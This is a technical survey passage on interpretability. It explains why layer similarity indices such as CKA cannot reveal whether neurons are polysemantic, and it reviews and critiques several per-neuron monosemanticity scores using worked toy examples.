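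CCA depends only on the subspace that a layer's neurons span, and rotating the layer does not change that subspace. SVCCA first drops directions with small singular values, but a rotation Q does not change which ones it drops. If X = USV^T, then XQ = US(Q^T V)^T, which has the same U and the same singular values. Raghu and colleagues write that SVCCA "has no preference for representations that are neuron (axes) aligned". They consider this desirable if a network spreads its representations over many neurons.

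Projection-weighted CCA needs a separate argument because a rotation can change its score. However, A and B still have the same score with every third layer. When the weights come from network A, a direction in the shared plane at an angle θ to the cat column has weight |cos θ| + |sin θ|. The perpendicular direction has the same weight, so the weighted average is the plain mean of the canonical correlations. The two weights are also equal in network B, and the plain mean is the same for A and B. If the weights come from the third layer instead, they depend only on that layer and the shared subspace, so the score is again the same for both networks.

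### Wrong in both directions

The three small networks show how a reader could go wrong by taking a similarity score as evidence about neurons:

| Pair | CCA | Linear CKA | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 in A, 2 in B |
| A and C | 1 | 0.714 | 1 in A, 1 in C |
| B and C | 1 | 0.714 | 2 in B, 1 in C |

The score can be perfect even when what the neurons respond to has changed completely. It can also fall when what they respond to has not changed at all, and by much more than in this table. Suppose two layers each have 100 neurons that respond to the same 100 uncorrelated features, one feature per neuron. In the first layer all neurons vary equally, and in the second a single neuron varies far more than the rest. CKA then approaches 1/√100, or 0.1, although the neurons match one to one.

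### Splitting the score by neuron

The numerator that Kornblith and colleagues derived for CKA, ‖Y^T X‖²_F, is a sum over the neurons in X, and neuron xⱼ contributes ‖Y^T xⱼ‖². These contributions depend on the choice of axes, so the proof above does not rule out using them to recover the missing information.

A neuron's contribution to the similarity score still does not measure how polysemantic the neuron is. Between networks A and B, all four entries of B^T A are 0.71 or −0.71. Their squares are 0.5, so each neuron in either network contributes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the total of 2. A neuron for cats therefore contributes as much as one that mixes cats with cars. Between A and C, C's cat neuron contributes 1 and its car neuron contributes 0.01. Both respond to a single feature, but the car neuron's activations are a tenth as large, and the contribution grows with the square of the activations.

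Rescaling every neuron to the same variance would fix this second problem, since it turns C back into A. It would not fix the first, because the neurons of A and B already have equal variances.

We can also compare a single neuron with a whole layer. The cat neuron and B's first neuron both have a CKA of 0.71 with network A. Their scores are equal because CKA measures how much a neuron varies along the strong directions of the other layer, and A's two directions are equally strong.

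### Comparing one neuron with one column

If each "layer" is a single centered column, the formula for CKA reduces to

CKA(x, y) = (x^T y)² / ((x^T x)(y^T y)),

which is the squared correlation between the two neurons. It is useful for finding neurons that behave alike, but it does not count features. The neuron that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, would have a CKA of 1 with an exact copy of itself. A pure cat neuron and a pure car neuron have a CKA of 0. Squaring also removes the sign, so a neuron that turns on for cats matches one that turns off for them.

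The result becomes informative if the second column is a label instead of a neuron, with a 1 for every image that contains the concept and a 0 for the others:

| Neuron | CKA with "cat" label | CKA with "car" label |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1 | 0 |
| A, second | 0 | 1 |
| B, first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, first | 1 | 0 |
| C, second | 0 | 1 |

This gives the right answer for all three networks, including C, because rescaling a neuron does not change its correlations. But the missing information comes from the labels, and CKA adds nothing to what an ordinary correlation would show.

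Labels also don't help measure how polysemantic a neuron is unless they are compared with individual neurons. When each network is compared as a whole with the "cat" label, the CKA is 0.71 for both A and B, as follows from the proof.

The labels must also vary separately in the data. Suppose ten images include four with neither a cat nor a car, four with both, one with only a cat and one with only a car. The two labels have a correlation of 0.6, so a neuron that responds only to cats has a CKA of 0.36 with the "car" label. Someone who counted every concept above 0.3 would call this neuron polysemantic. The same problem affects scores built for individual neurons.

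### Pointwise alignment

One measure derived from CKA does come with a claim about neurons. *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) introduced pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA), which scores each input separately. The score for input i is the cosine between row i of one layer's Gram matrix and row i of the other's. A high score means that the input's position relative to the other inputs is similar in both layers.

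PNKA is useful for finding the inputs on which two networks differ. Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. CKA between such networks is typically above 0.9 in the layer before the output, but an average of 710 of the 10,000 test images had a PNKA below 0.85. The networks disagreed most often on how to classify images with low PNKA.

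PNKA uses the same Gram matrices as CKA, and Kolling and colleagues prove that it has the same invariance to rotation. Every image has a PNKA score of 1 between networks A and B, and 0.714 between A and C. So PNKA alone cannot describe neurons any better than CKA can.

Kolling and colleagues delete one neuron at a time, compare the remaining layer with the full one, and look at the images whose scores fall most. In the layer before the output of a ResNet-18, most of these images belonged to one or two classes, so they conclude that the neurons are highly specialised. As a check, they used this method to choose the 50 neurons most associated with each class and trained a linear classifier on those alone. For cats, accuracy was 98.3%, against 82.2% with 50 random neurons and 0% with the 50 least associated with cats. These accuracies cover only images of cats, so a classifier that labelled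 too many images "cat" would also do well. Even so, the gap suggests that the deletions reveal something real about these neurons.

The information about the neurons comes from the deletion, which is not invariant to rotation. Removing neuron xⱼ subtracts xⱼxⱼ^T from the Gram matrix, and that term depends on where the axes lie. But the affected images do not necessarily show how many features the neuron responds to. Removing the cat neuron from network A lowers the PNKA of all four images to 0.71. Removing the first neuron from network B leaves the PNKA of the cat and car images at exactly 1 and reduces the rows of the other two images to zeros, for which no cosine exists. B's mixed neuron looks more specialised than A's cat neuron if specialisation is judged by how few images are affected.

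Real layers have hundreds of neurons, so this example exaggerates the effect of removing one. But when deleting a neuron affects two classes, the score still can't show whether the neuron is polysemantic. Someone has to judge that from the class labels. If the classes are frogs and trucks, the neuron is probably polysemantic, but if they are cats and dogs, it may just detect fur.

### What a rotation destroys

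A similarity measure could safely ignore the directions of individual neurons if those directions were arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues had reasons to regard rotation as harmless, mainly that training from random weights favours no direction. Khosla and Williams (2023) object in *Soft Matching Distance* that this overlooks the privileged basis that a nonlinearity such as ReLU can create.

In the rotation experiment described earlier, randomly rotating AlexNet's 256-unit layer reduced the number of recognisable concepts its units picked out by 80%. Bau and colleagues designed the experiment to decide between two explanations for why units pick out concepts. If most directions in activation space pick out some concept, a rotation should replace one set of concepts with another of about the same size. If training lines concepts up with individual neurons, a rotation should reduce their number.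 The result contradicts the first explanation, which earlier work had favoured after finding no difference between single units and random combinations of them.

They also rotated the layer gradually by raising the rotation matrix Q to a power α between 0 and 1. The number of concepts fell as α grew, but CKA between the original layer and every rotated version is 1. A later journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested.

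The count depends on automatic labelling, which Bau and colleagues checked against human judgement. People had found 194 of the layer's 256 units interpretable. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic descriptions and 91% of descriptions that other people had written. The automatic labels are imperfect, but hardly bad enough to produce an 80% drop by themselves. A more important limit is that Bau and colleagues credit each unit only with its best-matching concept, so the experiment does not measure how many concepts each unit responds to. It shows that the neuron axes line up with concepts much better than random axes do, but it does not test whether another set of axes would line up better still.

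Separately trained networks also share axes to some extent. Khosla and Williams paired the neurons of two image classifiers to make the average correlation between paired neurons as high as possible, then rotated one network in small steps and paired them again. The correlation fell as the rotation increased. This happened in early and late layers, between networks with different random starting weights, between two architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the networks had shared only their geometry, with axes pointing in unrelated directions, rotating one of them would not have changed the correlation.

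A few neurons in a layer might match well while the rest are arbitrary, or many neurons might each match slightly. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) examined this in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, comparing two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with a method that can leave out poorly matched neurons. Rotation lowered the match in every convolutional layer, whether they kept all the neurons or only the best-matched ones.

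*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extends the finding to the brain. The researchers report that axes are consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also find that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

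*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tests whether a network can recover from a rotation. It multiplies the first layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier by a random rotation, freezes it and retrains all the later layers, then does the same for the second layer, and so on through the network. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers kept random weights. This is consistent with Bau and colleagues' observation that a rotated layer can do everything the original could, because they rotated the layer's output, which the next layer can rotate back. A rotation before a ReLU changes which combinations of inputs the ReLU sets to zero, and no later layer can restore those.

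The same paper also examines whether training improves the one-to-one correlation between the neurons of two networks, and interprets the result as evidence against networks converging on the same neurons. Axes can therefore matter a great deal within each network and still differ between networks. Both findings are compatible with Khosla and Williams's results, which show a match that is better than chance but imperfect.

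Similarity in overall geometry can rise during training while the match between single axes falls. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) measured how well single axes matched during the training of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all but the smallest model, the match rate peaked within the first 500 to 2,000 training steps, then dropped and partly recovered. RSA, which served as a control because it ignores rotation, rose throughout training in the two largest models and so did not reveal the drop. Despite the drop, the advantage of the neuron axes over random ones grew slowly throughout training.

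The choice of measure can also affect conclusions about the brain. By RSA and linear regression, image classifiers closely resemble all three main visual pathways in the human brain, although the pathways have different functions. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) compared the networks and pathways using a measure that depends on the axes. It breaks responses down into 20 components with no negative values and records which images have the same most active component. By this measure, the networks resembled the ventral pathway, which handles object recognition, more than the other two. In a simulation, rotating the data further lowered this score, while the RSA score stayed high.

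Neurons can match across networks without being monosemantic. If every network trained on a certain dataset developed the same neuron for cat faces and car fronts, that neuron would match perfectly across networks, and rotating one network's activation space would break the match.

### When similar layers must have similar neurons

The proof allows any rotation, but some rotations may not be possible in a trained network. If a task is so demanding that only one arrangement of neurons can solve it, two networks with similar layers might also need similar neurons. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that this happens under certain conditions.

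The paper defines two kinds of alignment between layers. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one into the other. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other, apart from its scale. Both definitions apply to the values before the nonlinearity. A ReLU neuron counts as "used" if its value crosses zero on the task's inputs and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The paper's first theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used neuron in the earlier layer of one network has a distinct counterpart in the other.

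The proof relies on the kink in ReLU, the point where its slope changes from 0 to 1. An invertible linear map can move a kink but not remove it. If two layers are linearly related both before and after the nonlinearity, their kinks must therefore line up, and each kink belongs to a single neuron.

Networks A and B illustrate the principle if we treat their uncentered values as inputs to a ReLU. A's values are all 0 or 1, so the ReLU does not change them. B's second neuron has the value −0.71 for the car image, which the ReLU sets to 0. The neuron then responds only to a cat without a car, which no linear combination of "cat", "car" and a constant can do. The two layers have a CKA of 1 before the ReLU and 0.83 after it, so CKA detects the difference between them only after the ReLU.

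The theorem also gives a lower bound on the share of matching neurons:

share of neurons matched ≥ m_ℓ(ε) / d_ℓ

Here d_ℓ is the width of layer ℓ, and m_ℓ(ε) is the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that architecture can reduce its error on the task to ε. (It is unrelated to the measure m above.) Yamins and Nayebi define a task's difficulty as m_ℓ(ε). If a task needs at least 384 used neurons in a layer of 512, at least 75% of the neurons must match. If the layer has ten times as many neurons as the task needs, only a tenth of them are guaranteed to match.

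Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned, so a second theorem allows for small errors by subtracting a penalty that grows with the mismatch at the two layers. The penalty contains a constant that depends on the set of networks considered and on how close a match is required. The theorem shows that this constant is positive but does not give its value for a particular pair of networks. A measured similarity therefore does not give a percentage of matching neurons, and calculating m_ℓ(ε) would require knowing the smallest solution to the task.

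A further theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer. The match then extends back through the earlier layers one at a time, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. The theorem requires each layer to be minimal, with no redundant neurons, and holds for all weights except a set of measure zero. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that real networks might not be minimal, and that training might steer networks towards the excluded set. They regard testing both assumptions as a key point for future work.

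Even when all the assumptions hold, an ordinary CKA score can be low because matching neurons differ in scale, as those of A and C do, or in number. Suppose a network has ten identical cat neurons and one car neuron. Its neurons have the same directions as A's, but its CKA with A is 11/√202, or 0.77. With 100 cat neurons, CKA falls to 0.714, the same as for network C. A linear map can correct for copies by reweighting them, but CKA counts each one. Yamins and Nayebi show that RSA has the same problem. They also show that removing redundant copies and scale differences before the comparison leaves a core geometry to which their theorem applies.

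In the other direction, they prove that a nearly perfect linear CKA implies a good match after rotation and rescaling, which is a form of weak alignment. A CKA close to 1 at two adjacent layers could therefore serve as a premise of their theorem, provided that the neurons are used and the task is hard enough. Even in this best case, we could conclude only that the neurons of the two networks correspond. If the first network's neurons are already known to be monosemantic, the second's are too, but if nobody has examined either network, both could be polysemantic in the same way.

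The guarantee also depends on the part of the network. In transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that it holds inside the attention and feed-forward branches but not in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Two transformers can have linearly related residual streams at every layer and still use unrelated axes in those streams.

### Tasks that leave the axes free

Some tasks have no preferred axes because their inputs are symmetric. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give an example in which each stimulus is a direction on a circle, such as the orientation of an object. Four ReLU neurons respond most strongly to directions spaced 90 degrees apart. If all four preferred directions are rotated by the same offset φ, a linear readout with suitably rotated weights recovers the stimulus perfectly for any φ, so a task that treats all directions alike does not favor any offset.

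The neurons nevertheless look very different at different offsets. If we test them with four stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and set φ to 0, each stimulus activates exactly one neuron. If φ is 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons equally. The first code looks separated and the second looks mixed, although both contain the same information. If the test stimuli were at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees instead, the first code would look mixed and the second separated. How polysemantic these neurons appear therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of which directions to list as features.

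This change of offset turns the preferred directions before the ReLU acts, so it changes the inner products between stimuli, which a rotation of activation space would preserve. For neighbouring test stimuli, the inner product is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 at an offset of 0 and 0.5 at 45 degrees. CKA between the two codes on the first four stimuli is 2/√6, or 0.82. Here a lower CKA coincides with a change in how mixed the neurons look, but the difference does not affect what a network can do with the code.

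The example is consistent with Yamins and Nayebi's theorem. Opposite neurons in this code have opposite weights, and ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so their kinks cancel in the linear readout and the output does not reveal where the axes were. The task is also easy by Yamins and Nayebi's definition, because a network could solve it with neurons that never cross zero.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found similar effects in networks trained to encode images, where the symmetry is only implicit in the pixels. Continued training with stochastic gradient descent can also make a code drift from one equivalent arrangement to another, changing its similarity matrix. If the task singles out certain directions, the arrangements are no longer equivalent. For example, if a network must treat upright objects differently from tilted ones, the offset affects its performance, so training can favor particular axes.

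## Scoring individual neurons directly

A score for a single neuron needs a fixed set of axes and an outside standard for which inputs belong together, and a layer similarity index has neither.

Researchers use four kinds of standard to score neurons. Labels work if someone has annotated the inputs with the right concepts, as in Network Dissection. An embedding model, which turns similar inputs into vectors that point in similar directions, needs no annotation, but the score then depends on which inputs that model represents as similar. A person or another AI model can also look at the inputs and judge them. Known features are the most reliable standard, but they usually exist only in artificial data.

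### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score a neuron by the similarity of the images that activate it. They developed the score for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active units out of a large dictionary, but it also works for ordinary neurons:

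1. Pass N varied images through a separate image encoder and compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ of every pair of images n and m.
2. Record the neuron's activation for each image and rescale the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the results aₙ.
3. Give each pair of images the weight aₙaₘ, which is large only if both activate the neuron strongly.
4. Take the weighted average over all pairs of different images:

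MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Suppose the dataset contains two images of cats, two of cars and one of a tree. The encoder gives two images of the same kind a similarity of 0.9 and any other pair 0.1. If a neuron fires equally for both cats and for nothing else, only one pair has any weight, and the score is 0.9. If it fires equally for cats and cars, six pairs have equal weight. Two of them have a similarity of 0.9 and four have 0.1, so the score is 2.2/6, or 0.37. Network A's cat neuron and network B's first neuron differ in this way, so their scores differ even though CKA between the two layers is 1.

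The paper's printed equation divides by the number of pairs, N(N − 1), instead of the total weight. This is probably a misprint. With that divisor, a score could approach 1 only if nearly all images activated the neuron fully and looked alike, but Pach and colleagues report scores of 1.00 on a varied dataset. In the example, the printed equation would give 0.09 for the cat neuron and 0.22 for the mixed one, which ranks them in the wrong order. Dividing by the total weight matches the paper's description of the score as a weighted average.

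To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people two grids, each containing the 16 images that most activated one neuron, and asked which grid looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They asked 1,000 such questions and collected three answers to each. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time, averaged over small and large differences in score. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was only 56%, close to guessing. For differences above 0.8, the main text gives 93.5% and the appendix gives 100%. The score therefore separates clear cases well but is unreliable for ranking neurons with similar scores.

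Pach and colleagues then scored the neurons of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and the units of SAEs trained on its layers. In every layer they tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best SAE unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many units as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. Typical SAE units scored much lower. In the last layer, the mean score was at most 0.23 for any SAE, compared with 0.0135 for the original neurons.

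Sparser SAEs scored higher but lost more information. With one active unit per image, the mean score was 0.37, but the SAE reproduced 31% of the variance in the activations. With 50 active units, it reproduced 75%, and the mean score fell to 0.07.

### Why ordinary neurons score so low

The gap between neurons and SAE units is partly due to the method. Most of the activations came from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

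The rescaling step also lowers the scores of ordinary neurons. Suppose network B's second neuron has activations of 1 for cats, −1 for cars and 0 for the tree. Rescaling turns these into 1, 0 and 0.5, so the neuron now appears to respond moderately to the tree and not to the cars. Its score is 0.5, which reflects the similarity between the cats and the tree, even though its original activation for the tree was 0.

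If a neuron's activations are spread evenly around zero, most images fall near the middle of the scale and almost every pair has a substantial weight. The score then approaches the average similarity of all the images, regardless of which ones activate the neuron most. This would explain why the score barely distinguished between CLIP's original neurons, whose scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.001. SAE units avoid the problem because they are zero for most images.

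The average similarity of all image pairs also depends on the encoder. With DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, the mean score was 0.0135 for the original neurons in the last layer and 0.23 for the units of one SAE. With a smaller version of CLIP, the means were 0.48 and 0.62. The SAE's gains with the two encoders are closer when measured as a share of the distance from the original neurons' score to 1, at 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP. A MonoSemanticity score should therefore come with the encoder's name and the average similarity of all image pairs.

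The score should also be reported with the number of images that activate the unit. If only two do, the score is the similarity between those two, which may be near-duplicates or unrelated. This may be why the largest SAEs had both the highest scores, at 1.00, and some of the lowest, at about −0.1.

### The Polysemanticity Index

A low MonoSemanticity score does not show whether a neuron responds to two distinct things or to a loose assortment. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, look for distinct groups directly. They treat each channel of a convolutional network as a neuron and calculate its Polysemanticity Index (PSI) as follows:

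1. Find the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most, and embed each with CLIP.
2. Sort the embeddings into two, three, four and five clusters with the k-means algorithm. Keep the number of clusters with the highest average silhouette, which is the first component, S. For one patch, the silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to the other patches in its cluster and b is its mean distance to the nearest other cluster.
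3. Measure how well the clusters match the class labels of the images. This component, Q, is the normalised mutual information between clusters and labels. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they match perfectly.
4. Average the embeddings in each cluster and compare the result with 1,602 text prompts, such as class names in various phrasings. The component D is the gap in similarity between the best and second-best prompt, averaged over the clusters.
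5. Compare each component with 20 values from randomised data that have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For S, the calibrated value is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = (S − μ)/σ, and likewise for Q and D. A result at chance level becomes 0.5.
6. Multiply the three calibrated values.

For the two cats and two cars, the distance (1 minus the similarity) is 0.1 within each kind and 0.9 between kinds, so S is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. If all three components are two standard deviations above chance, each calibrated value is 0.88 and the PSI is 0.68. If one component is only at chance, the PSI falls to 0.39, so a neuron needs evidence from all three to score highly.

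Gupta and Kumar applied the index to the last two stages of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and compared the scores with those for randomised data. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen null one:

| Measure | AUROC, layer 4 | AUROC, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| S alone | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Q alone | 0.934 | 0.890 |
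| D alone | 0.874 | 0.820 |

One sentence in the paper gives the PSI an AUROC of 0.599 in layer 4, but the introduction and table put it at about 0.99. Even an AUROC of 0.987 shows only that real neurons differ from randomised data. Testing whether the index can distinguish polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones would require neurons whose status is already known.

### Problems with the index

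The randomisation for S cannot work as described. Gupta and Kumar apply the same random rotation to all 50 embeddings and recalculate the silhouette. A rotation preserves the angles between embeddings, so it changes neither their cosine distances nor the silhouette of any set of clusters. Apart from small differences due to the random starting points of k-means, the randomised scores equal the real one. The calibrated S should then be about 0.5 for every neuron, with an AUROC near 0.5 instead of 1.000.

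The code may differ from the description, for example by rotating each embedding separately. That would scatter the embeddings in all directions and make the comparison too easy, because patches from real photographs almost always form some clusters. Comparing against 50 random patches from the dataset would be a more demanding test.

D has a different weakness. It is higher when clusters are easy to name, but it does not compare the names. If a neuron's patches form two clusters of dogs in different poses, and "dog" is clearly the best name for both, D is high although the neuron responds to one thing.

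This affects how to interpret the paper's main finding, that neurons in layer 4 score much higher than those in layer 3. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth. But they note that high-scoring neurons in layer 3 respond to textures and simple patterns, while those in layer 4 respond to objects and parts such as dog faces and car wheels. Objects match class labels and text prompts better than textures do, so Q and D could rise with depth even if the neurons were no more polysemantic.

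The researchers also tested whether the clusters affect the neurons' activations. For ten high-scoring neurons in layer 4, they replaced the patch that most activated the neuron with another. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from an unrelated neuron lowered it, as expected. But a patch from the neuron's other cluster also lowered it, which is hard to explain if the neuron responds to both clusters. Perhaps the surrounding image matters, and a patch of foliage does not activate the neuron in the middle of a building. The clusters differ in their effect, but this is weak evidence that each is a separate feature of the neuron.

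The index is also unstable. The rank correlation between the scores from 50 patches and those from 40 was about 0.42, even though the 40 strongest patches are all among the 50. When Gupta and Kumar changed the text encoder used for D, the rank correlation across 200 neurons was 0.21. The PSI is not precise enough to rank individual neurons, but it may help to find ones worth inspecting, such as one in layer 4 whose patches split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage.

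### Clarity and polysemanticity in SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use two simpler measures. They collect the images that activate a neuron most, typically 30, and crop each to the part that matters for the neuron. They then embed the crops with a model such as CLIP. Clarity is the average cosine similarity of all pairs of crops. For polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm splits the crops into two groups. If v₁ and v₂ are the sums of the embeddings in each group,

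polysemanticity = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂).

For the neuron that responds to two cats and two cars, cos(v₁, v₂) is 0.4/3.8, so its polysemanticity is 0.89. The neuron that responds only to the two cats has a polysemanticity of 0.1.

The two measures are more informative together because they can disagree. Suppose one neuron's 30 crops all have a similarity of 0.3 to each other, while another neuron's crops form two groups of 15, with a similarity of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 across groups. Clarity is about 0.3 for both neurons. But if we split the first neuron's crops in half, its polysemanticity is 0.13, whereas the second neuron's is 0.81. The first neuron responds to something vague and the second to two distinct things. The MonoSemanticity score would be about the same for both, because it is also an average of similarities.

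Dreyer and colleagues tested their measures in user studies with more than 200 participants and found correlations above 0.74 with human ratings. Newer CLIP models gave scores that matched human ratings better than older ones did. The researchers also measured polysemanticity by how much clarity rose when the crops were split into groups, but this matched human ratings less well.

Dreyer and colleagues then compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet. ResNets had clearer neurons than vision transformers, a difference they attribute to ReLU. A small ResNet was more polysemantic than larger ones, as one would expect if it has to fit many features into few neurons. Penalising large activations during training made neurons clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made the neurons of one network clearer but more redundant.

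*DUNE* (2026) introduces a method for separating the features of polysemantic neurons and uses both measures, with 30 images per unit. Its method ranked first for clarity but second for polysemanticity, so reporting only one measure could have given a different ranking.

### A score without labels or an embedding model

Scores based on an embedding model are affected by the model's quirks. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen images was 0.52 with CLIP embeddings, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. MonoSemanticity scores were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, so part of a high score can come from an encoder that gives all images similar embeddings.

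Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative for SAEs that uses only the SAE's own units. They count a unit as active for an image if its activation is above its mean on the training data, and describe each image by its set of active units. To score a unit, they take pairs of images for which it is active and compare the two sets, P and R:

similarity = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|

The similarity of two images is the number of units active for both divided by the number active for at least one. A unit's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images. It is called the Tversky Monosemanticity Score because the formula is a special case of a similarity model by the psychologist Amos Tversky.

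The idea is that a single concept tends to appear in similar surroundings. If a unit responds to bird wings, the images that activate it often also activate units for beaks and feathers. If one image activates units for wings, beak and feathers, and another activates units for wings, beak and sky, they share two of four units, so their similarity is 0.5. If two images activate a mixed unit, but one also activates units for fur and whiskers and the other activates units for wheel and road, they share only one of five units, so their similarity is 0.2.

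However, some concepts appear in all kinds of surroundings. A unit that responds only to the colour red would get a low score, because red images share little else. The score also depends on how many units are active. If each image has m active units and two images share only the one being scored, their similarity is 1/(2m − 1), which is 0.11 for m = 5 and 0.02 for m = 25. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores in one type of SAE when they allowed fewer active units, and some of the increase could come from this arithmetic.

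The new score agreed well with the MonoSemanticity score for DINOv3, with rank correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. To see which score better reflected what the units do, the researchers trained a classifier on each SAE's units, removed the units most relevant to a class and measured how far its accuracy fell. They then correlated this drop with the average score across the 18 SAEs for each model. When they removed four units, the correlations were:

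| Model | Tversky-based score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The new score was clearly better only for CLIP, the model with the highest average similarity between images. These correlations also compare whole SAEs, which differ in how many units can be active at once. An SAE with few active units has to concentrate information about a class in them, which could raise both the score and the effect of removing those units.

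### Selectivity over a vocabulary

In a language model, one can score a neuron without any inputs. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compare a neuron's output weights with the vector that the model uses to predict each token in its vocabulary. This gives one cosine similarity c per token. They then calculate the excess kurtosis of these similarities:

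excess kurtosis = mean((c − μ)⁴)/σ⁴ − 3,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of c. A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0. The value is high if the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest.

Suppose a neuron has the same positive similarity to 50 of 50,000 tokens and a similarity of 0 to the others. Its excess kurtosis is about 995. With 500 tokens instead of 50, it would be about 95.

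The measure does not depend on which 50 tokens they are, so a neuron that promotes 50 words about cats has the same excess kurtosis as one that promotes 25 words about cats and 25 about cars. Kurtosis measures how selective a neuron is but not whether it is monosemantic, because it ignores whether the tokens are related. It also describes only a neuron's direct effect on the output, and the inputs that activate the neuron may be quite different from the tokens it promotes. Dravid and colleagues call it a proxy and use it to compare large groups of neurons, including how their selectivity changes with model size. This use is reasonable because a neuron that mixes many unrelated directions tends to have excess kurtosis near 0.

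For vision models, which have no vocabulary, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that most activated a neuron. It also saw maps of where in each image the neuron was active. As a check, it then classified ten new images, five that strongly activated the neuron and five that did not. It classified 79% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that GPT-5.4 can often identify what activates a neuron, but not that its judgments about monosemanticity are correct.

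### How broad may a concept be?

Whether a neuron responds to one concept or several depends on how broadly one defines a concept. As Dravid and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the concept is "mammal" and polysemantic if each species is a separate concept. Every score depends on such a definition, which is usually left unstated. A label-based score uses the dataset's categories, and an embedding-based score uses distances that the encoder learned. The instructions to GPT-5.4 explicitly allowed textures and patterns that are hard to name, and a stricter prompt would probably have resulted in fewer neurons being classified as monosemantic.

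The MonoSemanticity score partly measures how narrow a unit's concept is, and an experiment by Pach and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They trained an SAE on photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, with its units arranged in five nested groups. The smallest group had to reproduce the activations by itself, so its units tended to learn broad concepts. The mean score rose from 0.06 in that group to 0.24 among the units added last, which generally also responded to more closely related species. A unit that detected all plants and nothing else would be monosemantic by most definitions, but it would score low because plants look so varied.

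Language adds a further complication, because one word can have several meanings. If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about money and about rivers, it may combine two concepts or simply detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates these possibilities using pairs of sentences that share only a word, only a meaning, both, or neither. It compares which neurons are active in each case and argues that shared words can distort measures of superposition.

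No agreed definition settles such cases. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that can be recognised in different contexts, and say that it need not correspond to anything people can describe. By this definition, a neuron could respond to a single concept that looks to us like a mixture of unrelated things. The neuron would then count as polysemantic under any score based on human labels, human judges or CLIP.

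None of the scores in this section tests whether changing a neuron also changes the model's behaviour, which the definition of polysemanticity requires. Testing this takes a separate experiment. For example, Pach and colleagues asked a model for a love poem and increased the activation of an SAE unit for pencils. The higher the activation, the more the poem was about pencils. This confirms that the unit affects what the model writes about pencils, but a full test of monosemanticity would also have to rule out effects on other subjects.

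### What top activations leave out

The PSI uses a neuron's top 50 patches, SemanticLens usually uses 30 crops, and the GPT-5.4 judge is given 20 images. A neuron may respond strongly to one feature and moderately to another, and the second feature may not appear among these examples. Dravid and colleagues varied the number of images from 2 to 50 and found that the judge labelled fewer neurons monosemantic when given more images. The result began to stabilise at around 20 images.

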